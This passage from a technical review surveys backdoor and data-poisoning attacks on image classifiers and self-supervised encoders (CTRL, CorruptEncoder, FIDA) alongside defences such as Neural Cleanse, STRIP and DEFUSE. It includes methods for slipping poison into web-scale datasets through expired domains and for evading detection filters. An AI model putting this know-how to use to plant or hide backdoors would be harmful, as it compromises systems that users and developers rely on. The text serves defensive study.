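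Li and colleagues explain the link with a simplified model that treats the feature vector of a triggered picture as a mixture, $(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$, where $f(x)$ comes from the picture, $f(r)$ from the trigger, and $\alpha$ is the trigger's share. Multiplying the vectors of two views gives three terms, which match picture with picture, trigger with trigger, and trigger with picture. The last term creates the backdoor. Its weight, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is 0.09 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, peaks at 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when $\alpha$ is 0.9.

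A trigger can be too strong as well as too weak. When Li and colleagues increased its strength in both the poisoned and the test images, the attack success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0%. In a supervised attack, which ties the trigger directly to a label, the rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

### CorruptEncoder and CTRL compared

With 1% of the training set poisoned, CTRL succeeded 61.9% to 85.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method, and 20.4% to 39.2% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the same tests, a patch at a random position succeeded 33.2% to 53.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a patch fixed in the corner did no better than chance. The abstract's figure of at least 99% for CTRL is for CIFAR-10 with a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned pictures. In the main experiments, the trigger was twice as strong at test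 time.

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on encoders trained with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes. They poisoned 650 images, or 0.5% of the data.

| Downstream task | Clean encoder | Saha and colleagues' attack | CTRL | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 ImageNet classes | 0.4% | 5.5% | 28.8% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 0.4% | 14.3% | 20.5% | 89.9% |
| Breeds of pets | 1.5% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 72.1% |
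| Kinds of flower | 0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 89.0% |

CTRL's results here are close to those from the CTRL paper's ImageNet tests, so the comparison seems fair to CTRL. CorruptEncoder's attacker also used only three pictures of the target class, while the other two attacks used 650. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the clean encoder's on all four tasks.

Like BadEncoder, CorruptEncoder fails if the downstream classifier misclassifies the reference object. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by making some of the poisoned pictures from two joined photographs of the target class, which draws the reference object closer to the rest of its class. On the second task, this raised the success rate from 89.9% to 97.8% without adding more poisoned pictures. They also adapted the attack to picture–caption pairs, where it outperformed Carlini and Terzis's, particularly when the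 training set had few pairs related to the target class.

CTRL's poisoned pictures are much harder to spot than CorruptEncoder's, which contain a pasted object and a patch of random colours. This difference may matter less than it would for a labelled data set, because an encoder's developers are unlikely to look at individual pictures among millions.

CTRL's backdoor also survived fine-tuning fairly well. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 86.3% when the user trained only the classifier and 71.7% when they trained the encoder too. BadEncoder's backdoor nearly disappeared in Sha and colleagues' fine-tuning test, but the two tests differ too much to establish that poisoned data produces more durable backdoors. In the CTRL test, the encoder had already learned from CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning may have changed it less.

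An attacker who guesses the user's classes wrongly may still do damage. With CTRL, the trigger lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5% when the encoder was trained on CIFAR-100 and the classifier classified CIFAR-10 images. When the user's classifier lacked the target class, it tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, such as "bus" instead of "truck".

### Attacks on one chosen picture

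PoisonedEncoder, by Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), also exploits random cropping, but it has no trigger. The attacker wants downstream classifiers to assign one particular picture to a chosen target class, for example to classify a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign. They join that picture to various pictures of the target class, side by side or one above the other, and add the results to the pre-training data. When two random crops of a combined picture fall on different halves, the loss draws the chosen picture towards the target class.

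With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the data sets. Each figure comes from only ten trials, with one chosen picture per trial. The attack is targeted poisoning and doesn't meet the definition of a backdoor, because the attacker has no pattern to add to other pictures.

Other researchers have turned the method into a backdoor by using pictures with a trigger. This version succeeded 44.4% to 76.7% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but only about 11% of the time, close to chance, in Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. The difference may reflect how each group adapted the attack more than how well joining pictures works in general.

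Targeted poisoning is even easier with captions. Carlini and Terzis paired a chosen picture with captions describing the wrong class. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million, and 20% of the time with 15 in a dataset of 15 million.

### Getting poison into a web-scale data set

All these attacks assume that poisoned pictures reach the encoder's developers. Developers filter large collections automatically, for instance to remove duplicates, but Carlini and Terzis point out that these filters are meant to reduce noise, not stop attackers. Saha and colleagues give the example of SEER, an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram pictures, too many to inspect one by one.

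Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described a more direct route in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many of the largest data sets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned pictures. That is about 40,000 pictures, the same share as in the 300-pair experiment. The new owner can't rewrite the captions in the list, so this attacker is somewhat weaker than the one in that experiment.

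Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, so that a downloader can reject any picture that someone has replaced since the list appeared. Hashes don't help if the picture was already poisoned when the data set's creators found it. Checking them can also exclude harmless pictures that a website has resized or recompressed.

The possible damage has grown since the first attacks. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis knew of no security-critical system that used a classifier of this kind. In *DEFUSE*, a paper on detecting backdoors in encoders, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe companies that sell cloud access to such encoders, and note that image generators and search systems build on them. This doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a public encoder in practice. The experiments above used data sets that researchers had poisoned themselves, most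 of which had far fewer pictures than a commercial encoder learns from.

### What recent attackers control

Chen and colleagues distinguish attackers who control the training completely from those who contribute data and know only that the developers use self-supervised training. Papers on the two kinds of attacker can use very similar language. For example, *The Platonic Defense* includes poisoned-data attacks in its tests, but its threat model gives the attacker control of pre-training.

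According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, researchers have recently extended data poisoning by optimising triggers for their effect on the encoder's features and by adapting poisoning to federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

Other new attacks on self-supervised encoders require access to the weights. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attacks face encoders. It uses BadEncoder's threat model, with face pictures as the shadow dataset, so an attacker who could only post pictures online couldn't carry it out. DSBA requires even more access, since its attacker runs the encoder's training.

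FIDA's trigger is a change to the face itself, such as a different eyebrow shape or make-up. Its loss resembles BadEncoder's, with an extra term that makes a triggered face's features change a lot when someone adds noise to the image. This term is meant to defeat filters such as STRIP, which look for unusual stability. Chen and colleagues report that FIDA evaded the filters of this type that they tested.

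The image-quality tests of the make-up trigger used simulated blur, compression and noise, so they don't show whether a person could set off the backdoor by wearing the make-up in front of a real camera.

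## What defenders can inspect, and what they have found

A company that suspects a backdoor can inspect only what it has. If it trained the classifier itself, it has the labelled images. If it downloaded a finished classifier, it may have only the weights and some test pictures. If it built on someone else's encoder, its own data and training records are clean, so checking them won't reveal the backdoor. Researchers developed most defences for conventional attacks, and those defences do much worse against poisoned encoders.

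### Searching the training data

In 2018, Tran, Li and Mądry published spectral signatures, a method for finding poisoned images in a labelled training set. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the feature vectors of all the images in one class. They subtract the average vector, then find the direction along which the vectors vary most. An image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, does the same for the other classes, and retrains.

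Suppose the class "truck" contains six pictures of trucks, with values of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 along this direction, and two stamped pictures of cats, each with a value of 9. The average is 3.375. Each picture's score is its squared distance from that average, so the trucks score at most 5.6 and the cats score 31.6.

This works only if the poisoned images are numerous and unusual enough to determine the direction of greatest variation. If there are very few, ordinary differences between trucks may determine it instead. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which small poisoning rates or specially designed triggers defeated most existing defences, including other kinds.

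The poisoned images also have to be in the stored labelled data, which they aren't in the Trojaning attack, the blind attack or BadEncoder. Poisoned pre-training data does contain them, but it has no class labels to sort the images by. PatchSearch, a filter for such data, clusters the images and uses the clusters in place of classes. According to Chen and colleagues' DEFUSE paper, it assumes that the trigger is a visible coloured patch, and CTRL's faint colour pattern doesn't fit that assumption.

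A defender who controls training can also limit the effect of poisoned images without finding them. Gradient shaping caps the gradient of each example and adds random noise, so a small group of images can't change the weights very much. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests, it stopped a backdoor created by poisoning 1% of the data, but it didn't stop their blind attack through the training code. The blind attack also defeated the backdoor detectors they tested, so they proposed checking the computational graph instead.

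### The smallest mask for each label

Neural Cleanse needs no poisoned images. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, assume that the defender has the classifier's weights, some correctly labelled clean pictures and enough computing power to run a long search. For each label $y_t$, the program looks for the mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, F(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

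Here $X$ is the set of clean pictures, and $A$ stamps the pattern on a picture through the mask. Mask values range from 0 to 1 so that gradient descent can adjust them. A value of 0.3 replaces 30% of a pixel's colour with the pattern's. The first term rewards sending every picture to $y_t$, and $|m|$, the sum of the mask values, penalises a large mask. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the final mask and pattern send more than 99% of the pictures to $y_t$.

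A single change usually has to be large to make a clean classifier label images of cats, ships and birds as trucks. If an attacker has trained the classifier to label any image with a certain 16-pixel square as a truck, changing those 16 pixels is enough. The smallest mask (the set of pixels to change) for the target label therefore has at most 16 pixels, while the backdoor sets no such limit for the other labels.

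The program then checks whether any mask is unusually small. If $s_i$ is the mask size for label $i$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median of all the sizes, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_i-\tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}_j\,|s_j-\tilde{s}|$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The constant 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation if the mask sizes are normally distributed. Wang and colleagues treat a label as backdoored if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

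Suppose a ten-class classifier gives these invented mask sizes:

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 12 | 70 | 5.90 |
| Ship | 70 | 12 | 1.01 |
| Deer | 74 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 78 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Dog | 80 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Bird | 84 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 86 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Frog | 90 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Car | 95 | 13 | 1.10 |
| Aeroplane | 101 | 19 | 1.60 |

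The two middle sizes are 80 and 84, so the median is 82. The distances from it, in order, are 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, 13, 19 and 70, and their median is 8. The denominator is therefore $1.4826 \times 8 = 11.86$, and the index for "truck" is $70/11.86 = 5.90$.

If the mask for "truck" had a size of 60, it would still be the smallest of the ten, but its index would be only 1.85 and the classifier would pass. The method also depends on most labels being clean. If the five smallest masks had sizes of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, the median would fall to 50, the spread would grow, and the smallest mask's index would be 0.70. With only two classes, the index is always 0.67 because both masks are equally far from the median.

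### Different traces of BadNets and Trojaning

Wang and colleagues tested their detection method on four classifiers they had backdoored with BadNets and two face recognisers from Liu and colleagues' Trojaning attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The method also flagged some clean labels, including those for 23 of the 1,283 people in one face recogniser.

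The recovered triggers differed between the two attacks:

| Classifier | Attack | Size of the original trigger | Size of the recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | BadNets | 576 | 171.1 |
| Face recogniser, square trigger | Trojaning | 3,481 | 311.2 |
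| Face recogniser, watermark trigger | Trojaning | 3,598 | 574.2 |

For BadNets, the recovered trigger appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the original. For Trojaning, it appeared elsewhere in the picture, looked different and was much smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Trojaning connects the target to particular neurons, which other patterns can also activate.

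Repairing a classifier with the recovered trigger can leave the attacker's original trigger working. In one test, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in a late layer that reacted most to the recovered trigger. In the traffic-sign classifier backdoored with BadNets, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. In the face recogniser with the square trigger, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested that repair only with the recovered trigger would have thought it had mostly worked.

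The search takes longer when there are more labels. On one graphics processor, it took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 people as labels, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that completes the search only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the others. A full search of a Trojaning model, which has 2,622 people as labels, can take 17 days.

Wang and colleagues also looked for ways to defeat their own method. On traffic signs, it missed white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the picture, because the recovered mask was about as large as those for clean labels. It also became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors. A trigger that works only on pictures from one class can also escape detection, unless the defender runs a separate search for every pair of source and target labels. The WaNet experiments showed that a network can also respond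 to a change that no small patch can imitate.

Liu and colleagues' simpler test, checking whether a classifier's mistakes favour one label, consistently failed on Wang and colleagues' backdoored traffic sign classifier.

### Pruning and retraining a classifier

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data. It assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary pictures don't need. The BadNets sign detectors fit this assumption because they had groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. But if the same neurons recognise both trucks and the trigger, removing them also reduces clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their traffic sign classifier, its accuracy dropped rapidly.

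Their own preferred repair, unlearning, uses the recovered trigger as a training example. They took 10% of the clean training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those pictures without changing the labels, and fine-tuned the classifier for one pass. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on clean pictures alone. (For the public figures, they used all the training data because there was so little of it.)

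| Classifier | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% |
| Public figures, BadNets | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% |
| Face recogniser, Trojaning square | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% |
| Face recogniser, Trojaning watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

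Fine-tuning on clean data removed most or all of the Trojaning backdoors but barely affected those from BadNets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojaning attack retunes a few specific neurons, which are easy to reset, whereas BadNets changes every layer. Unlearning worked on both, even though the recovered Trojaning triggers looked nothing like the originals.

The defences look weaker against a wider range of attacks. Peng and colleagues gave several defences 5% of the clean training data and compared how much each reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10. The last column shows their own method, which also works on encoders.

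| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Weight symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 88.74% | 1.17% | 1.01% | 1.90% |
| BadNets, 1% | 74.73% | 2.29% | 0.77% | 1.26% |
| Blended pattern, 5% | 99.61% | 49.47% | 99.61% | 10.53% |
| Sample-specific, 5% | 94.91% | 16.27% | 94.91% | 2.18% |
| Sample-specific, 1% | 73.44% | 7.68% | 0.46% | 2.18% |
| Label-consistent, 5% | 98.33% | 72.99% | 0.64% | 2.38% |
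| Narcissus, 1% | 82.87% | 44.88% | 47.87% | 7.88% |

Where Neural Cleanse left the success rate unchanged, it presumably found no unusual label and so made no repair. It missed the sample-specific backdoor at 5% poisoning but almost completely removed it at 1%, so more poison doesn't always make a backdoor easier to find. The overall pattern matches *BackdoorBench*, where a blended trigger was also harder to remove than BadNets.

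### Filtering incoming pictures

STRIP, the overlay test that Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks each picture as it arrives, without changing the classifier. It measures how uncertain the predictions are under the overlays, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. If an overlaid picture of a cat gets a 50% probability of "cat" and 50% of "dog", the entropy is 1 bit. If a trigger keeps the probability of "truck" at 99% and the rest goes to one other class, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. The filter averages the entropy over all the overlays and rejects pictures whose average is unusually low.

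This assumes that the trigger still works under an overlay, whatever else the picture shows. A trigger that works only on cats violates the assumption, because an overlay can make the picture look less like a cat. A trigger made for one particular picture also violates it, as does FIDA's deliberately unstable trigger.

Wang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to build a filter that rejects pictures that strongly activate the neurons linked to the recovered trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed less than 1.63% of pictures with the trigger on the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojaning models. Like unlearning, the filter can be used only after the search has found a backdoor.

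### The same detectors on BadEncoder's classifiers

Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and a defence called PatchGuard on the three backdoored downstream classifiers from their main experiments with the CIFAR-10 encoder.

| Downstream task | Anomaly index | Certified accuracy with PatchGuard | Attack success with PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 1.940 | 0% | 56.34% |
| House numbers | 1.340 | 0% | 59.89% |
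| STL10 | 1.251 | 0% | 46.46% |

All three indices are below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse would not have flagged any of the classifiers. The traffic sign classifier's index is close to 2, and a slightly lower threshold would have flagged it. Jia and colleagues don't give indices for clean downstream classifiers, so it isn't clear whether the backdoor raised the index.

Trigger size doesn't explain the difference in detection well. BadEncoder used a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and Neural Cleanse detected larger BadNets squares in Wang and colleagues' tests on traffic-sign images of the same resolution, although the networks were different. Neural Cleanse also can't test the encoder directly, because it searches for a trigger label by label and an encoder has no labels.

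MNTD, another detector, learns from examples what a backdoored classifier looks like. Jia and colleagues trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored classifiers on STL10, recorded their outputs for a set of pictures, and trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart. They tested it on ten clean and ten backdoored downstream classifiers. Its average accuracy over 50 training runs was 0.5, the same as guessing. Jia and colleagues suspect MNTD failed because BadEncoder doesn't compromise the training of the downstream classifier. MNTD's backdoored examples all came from compromised classifier training, so it may have learned to recognise only the effects of that training.

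Jia and colleagues therefore repeated the test with encoders, using BadEncoder to make the backdoored examples. MNTD's average accuracy was 0.52. This is stronger evidence against MNTD because the examples now matched the attack, but the test set had only six encoders. The researchers acknowledge that more training examples might help, since MNTD's developers had used up to 2,048 of each kind.

PatchGuard limits the effect of a patch rather than detecting a backdoor. It uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few features, and it masks features that have a suspiciously large influence. Its certified accuracy is the share of pictures it can prove it will classify correctly despite any patch up to a given size. For BadEncoder's 10-by-10 square, certified accuracy was 0% on all three tasks, although PatchGuard roughly halved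 the attack's success rate. Jia and colleagues think the guarantee is too pessimistic here, because it allows for a different patch on every picture and the backdoor uses the same one each time.

### Searching an encoder for a trigger

DECREE, which Feng, Tao and colleagues published in 2023, was the first detector for pre-trained encoders that needed neither a downstream classifier nor labels. It looks for a small patch that gives many pictures nearly the same feature vector, much as Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that gives them the same label. An encoder is suspicious if a very small patch is enough to do this. The defender needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled pictures.

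The method assumes that triggered pictures end up close together in feature space. BadEncoder's do, but DRUPE spreads them out, which removes the signal.

Later tests of DECREE were less favourable. Chen and colleagues used it as a baseline for detecting individual pictures containing a trigger, and it did no better than chance on either BadEncoder or DRUPE. This comparison may be unfair to DECREE, which was originally designed to judge whole encoders.

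### Comparing an encoder with others

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) builds on the observation that large encoders tend to represent the same pictures as similar, even when they were trained separately and in different ways. If a suspect encoder represents a picture as a truck and two trusted encoders represent it as a dog, something is wrong with the suspect encoder's output.

Feature vectors from different encoders aren't directly comparable, so the defender first trains a network to translate them into a common form. For a translated vector $h_s$ from the suspect encoder and vectors $h_1,\dots,h_K$ from $K$ trusted ones, the compatibility score is

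$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

where training determines $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The network learns to give high scores to vectors that come from the same picture and low scores when the suspect encoder's vector comes from a different one. It needs no labels and no triggered pictures.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10, $\beta$ is −5, and there are two trusted encoders. If a clean picture of a dog has cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, its score is $10 \times 0.75 - 5 = 2.5$. Adding the trigger lowers the similarities to 0.1 and 0.2, and the score to −3.5.

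A related network can also repair the features by moving them towards values inferred from the trusted encoders. Averaged over seven attacks on image encoders, including BadEncoder, DRUPE, CTRL and CorruptEncoder, this reduced the attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and clean accuracy didn't suffer. On two attacks on image–text encoders, the success rate fell to zero, and accuracy on triggered pictures was 54.80%.

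The paper proves that the scores for matching and mismatched vectors differ on average by at least the amount of information the encoders share. The proof covers mismatched vectors that come from other pictures chosen at random. A backdoor moves features to a place the attacker chooses, so the proof applies only approximately to real attacks.

The defence depends on its trusted encoders being clean. In a test with four of them, the attacker knew about the defence and could also corrupt some of the trusted encoders. The attack never succeeded when all four were clean. Corrupting only SigLIP2 raised the success rate to 25.7%, while corrupting any one of the other three didn't change it. With two corrupted encoders, the rate was between 46.2% and 78.2% if SigLIP2 was one of them and at most 0.5% otherwise.

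A user with two trusted encoders could instead build the classifier on one of those, so the defence is most useful when the suspect encoder offers something the trusted ones don't. The tests covered nine backdoor attacks but not DSBA or FIDA, whose triggers vary with the picture.

### Redrawing the picture from its features

DEFUSE, from 2026, needs only one trusted encoder but adds an image generator. Chen and colleagues fine-tune a public generator to produce a picture from the suspect encoder's feature vector. They then use DINOv2, the trusted encoder, to compare the generated picture with the original. If a picture of a dog has a trigger for "banana", the generator should produce something like a banana, and its similarity to the original will be low. By default, DEFUSE flags a picture if the similarity is below 0.1.

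The generator can't reproduce a picture exactly, because the feature vector doesn't retain details such as the position of each object. This is why Chen and colleagues compare what the pictures show and not their pixels. On BadEncoder, comparing pixels gave an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.931 for DINOv2. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one.)

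The defender needs clean, unlabelled pictures to fine-tune the generator, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training data. In the main experiments, they came from 900 ImageNet classes. Mixing in as many as 30,000 triggered pictures, about 3.3% of the total, hardly affected the results.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and seems to be about 0.5 for random guessing in these tests. DBCL searches for pictures in unusually sparse or dense parts of the feature space.

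| Attack | DECREE | DBCL | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Carlini and Terzis's captions | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

DEFUSE did best overall, and DRUPE's hiding of triggered features didn't defeat it. But these tests appear to use as many triggered pictures as clean ones, which makes precision look better than it would be in practice. On BadEncoder, DEFUSE found 93.4% of the triggered pictures, and 84.3% of the pictures it flagged had a trigger. If the numbers were equal, it also flagged about 17% of the clean pictures. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 pictures had a trigger, it would catch 93 and wrongly flag about 1,700 clean ones.

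Chen and colleagues tested a data set with only 1% triggered pictures, allowing each defence to remove at most 10% of the data. Almost all the defences failed. DEFUSE and DBCL succeeded only against Carlini and Terzis's attack. Training an extra classifier with 10,000 clean pictures greatly improved the results, but a defender may not have that many.

An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can also change the picture slightly so that the drawing is more similar to it. This lowered the AUROC to 0.78, but adding random noise to the pictures brought it back up to 0.90.

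DEFUSE is less useful for repairing pictures. When Chen and colleagues replaced triggered pictures with the generator's versions, the success rate of Carlini and Terzis's attack fell from 95.2% to 8.0%, but the classifier labelled only 22.0% of the new pictures correctly. They tested seven attacks, which did not include FIDA or DSBA.

### Changing the weights by symmetry

Both those defences have to run every time the encoder processes a picture. Peng and colleagues instead change the encoder once, without needing to know whether it has a backdoor. Their method relies on the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't affect the network's output.

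Averaging the weights of two networks that behave identically can produce a network that behaves quite differently. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, one with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4, and the other with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0. For a positive input $x$, the output is $1x \times 4 + 3x \times 0 = 4x$. Swapping the neurons still gives $4x$. But averaging the weights of the two versions makes all four weights 2, so the output becomes $2x \times 2 + 2x \times 2 = 8x$.

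The defender rearranges the neurons of the backdoored network $\theta_A$ to make a copy $\theta_B$ whose neurons match the original's as poorly as possible. They then connect the two with a curve

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_C + t^2\,\theta_B$$

and train $\theta_C$ on clean data so that networks along the curve work well on clean pictures. Nothing in this training restores the response to the trigger. For classifiers, Peng and colleagues take the network at $t=0.4$, which gives weights of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 to the three sets of parameters. Its clean accuracy is poor, so they rearrange its neurons to match the original's again and train another curve between the two. They repeat the whole procedure three times for classifiers and twice for encoders, where they use $t=0.25$.

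The method needs 5% of the clean training data and the original training procedure, but no labels if the original training had none. On BadEncoder, with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Downstream task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 99.65% | 4.44% | 76.74% | 71.11% |
| German traffic signs | 98.79% | 1.68% | 81.12% | 77.57% |
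| House numbers | 98.71% | 10.26% | 63.12% | 64.13% |

An older method, which trains a similar curve without rearranging the neurons, also removed the backdoor on STL10 and traffic signs, but on house numbers the attack still succeeded 65.58% of the time. This method did almost nothing against a blended trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier. At least some encoder backdoors therefore seem easier to remove than conventional ones, even though they are harder to detect.

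On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 1% blended poison, the method reduced the attack success rate from 98.04% to 6.35%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 84.90% to 75.88%. On encoders, Peng and colleagues tested the method only against BadEncoder and CTRL, so it isn't known whether it also works against DRUPE or CorruptEncoder. A user who downloads an encoder may also lack a sample of its training data. For CLIP, whose training data isn't public, Peng and colleagues used about 120,000 captioned pictures from another collection.

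### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Each of these detectors looks for a particular trace, which an attacker can try to remove. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

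One of their results shows how an attacker can hide a backdoor from a defender who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, the cryptographic code that proves who wrote a message. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. This works for any classifier, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. But someone who can read the model's definition could find the signature check.

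The other main result covers a defender who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to special kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, in which the training program draws a large set of random numbers to turn an input into features, then trains only a linear classifier on top. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern, and leaves the data and the rest of the training unchanged. Anyone who knows the secret can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Detecting the pattern would require solving a version of the learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one layer of random neurons, under a different assumption.

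Neither of these fully visible models is an ordinary deep network that learns all its weights by gradient descent, and the theorem doesn't show that BadNets or BadEncoder can be made undetectable in this sense. If its assumptions hold, though, it does rule out a universal detector, so a classifier that passes every efficient test could still have a backdoor.

But a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Peng and colleagues' method, for example, treats every network as if it might have one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a repair will work, and Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can build some backdoors that still work after further gradient descent. They suggest instead adding random noise to each input when the model is used and combining its answers for several noisy copies. This reduces accuracy somewhat but can stop a backdoor that depends on small,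 precise changes to the input. A large patch may still trigger the backdoor despite the noise.

Defenders can still prevent the random-feature attack, which requires the dishonest trainer to choose the random numbers. A company that trains the model itself can draw its own numbers and run trusted code on trusted data. If it outsources the training, it can supply the numbers and require proof that the trainer used them.
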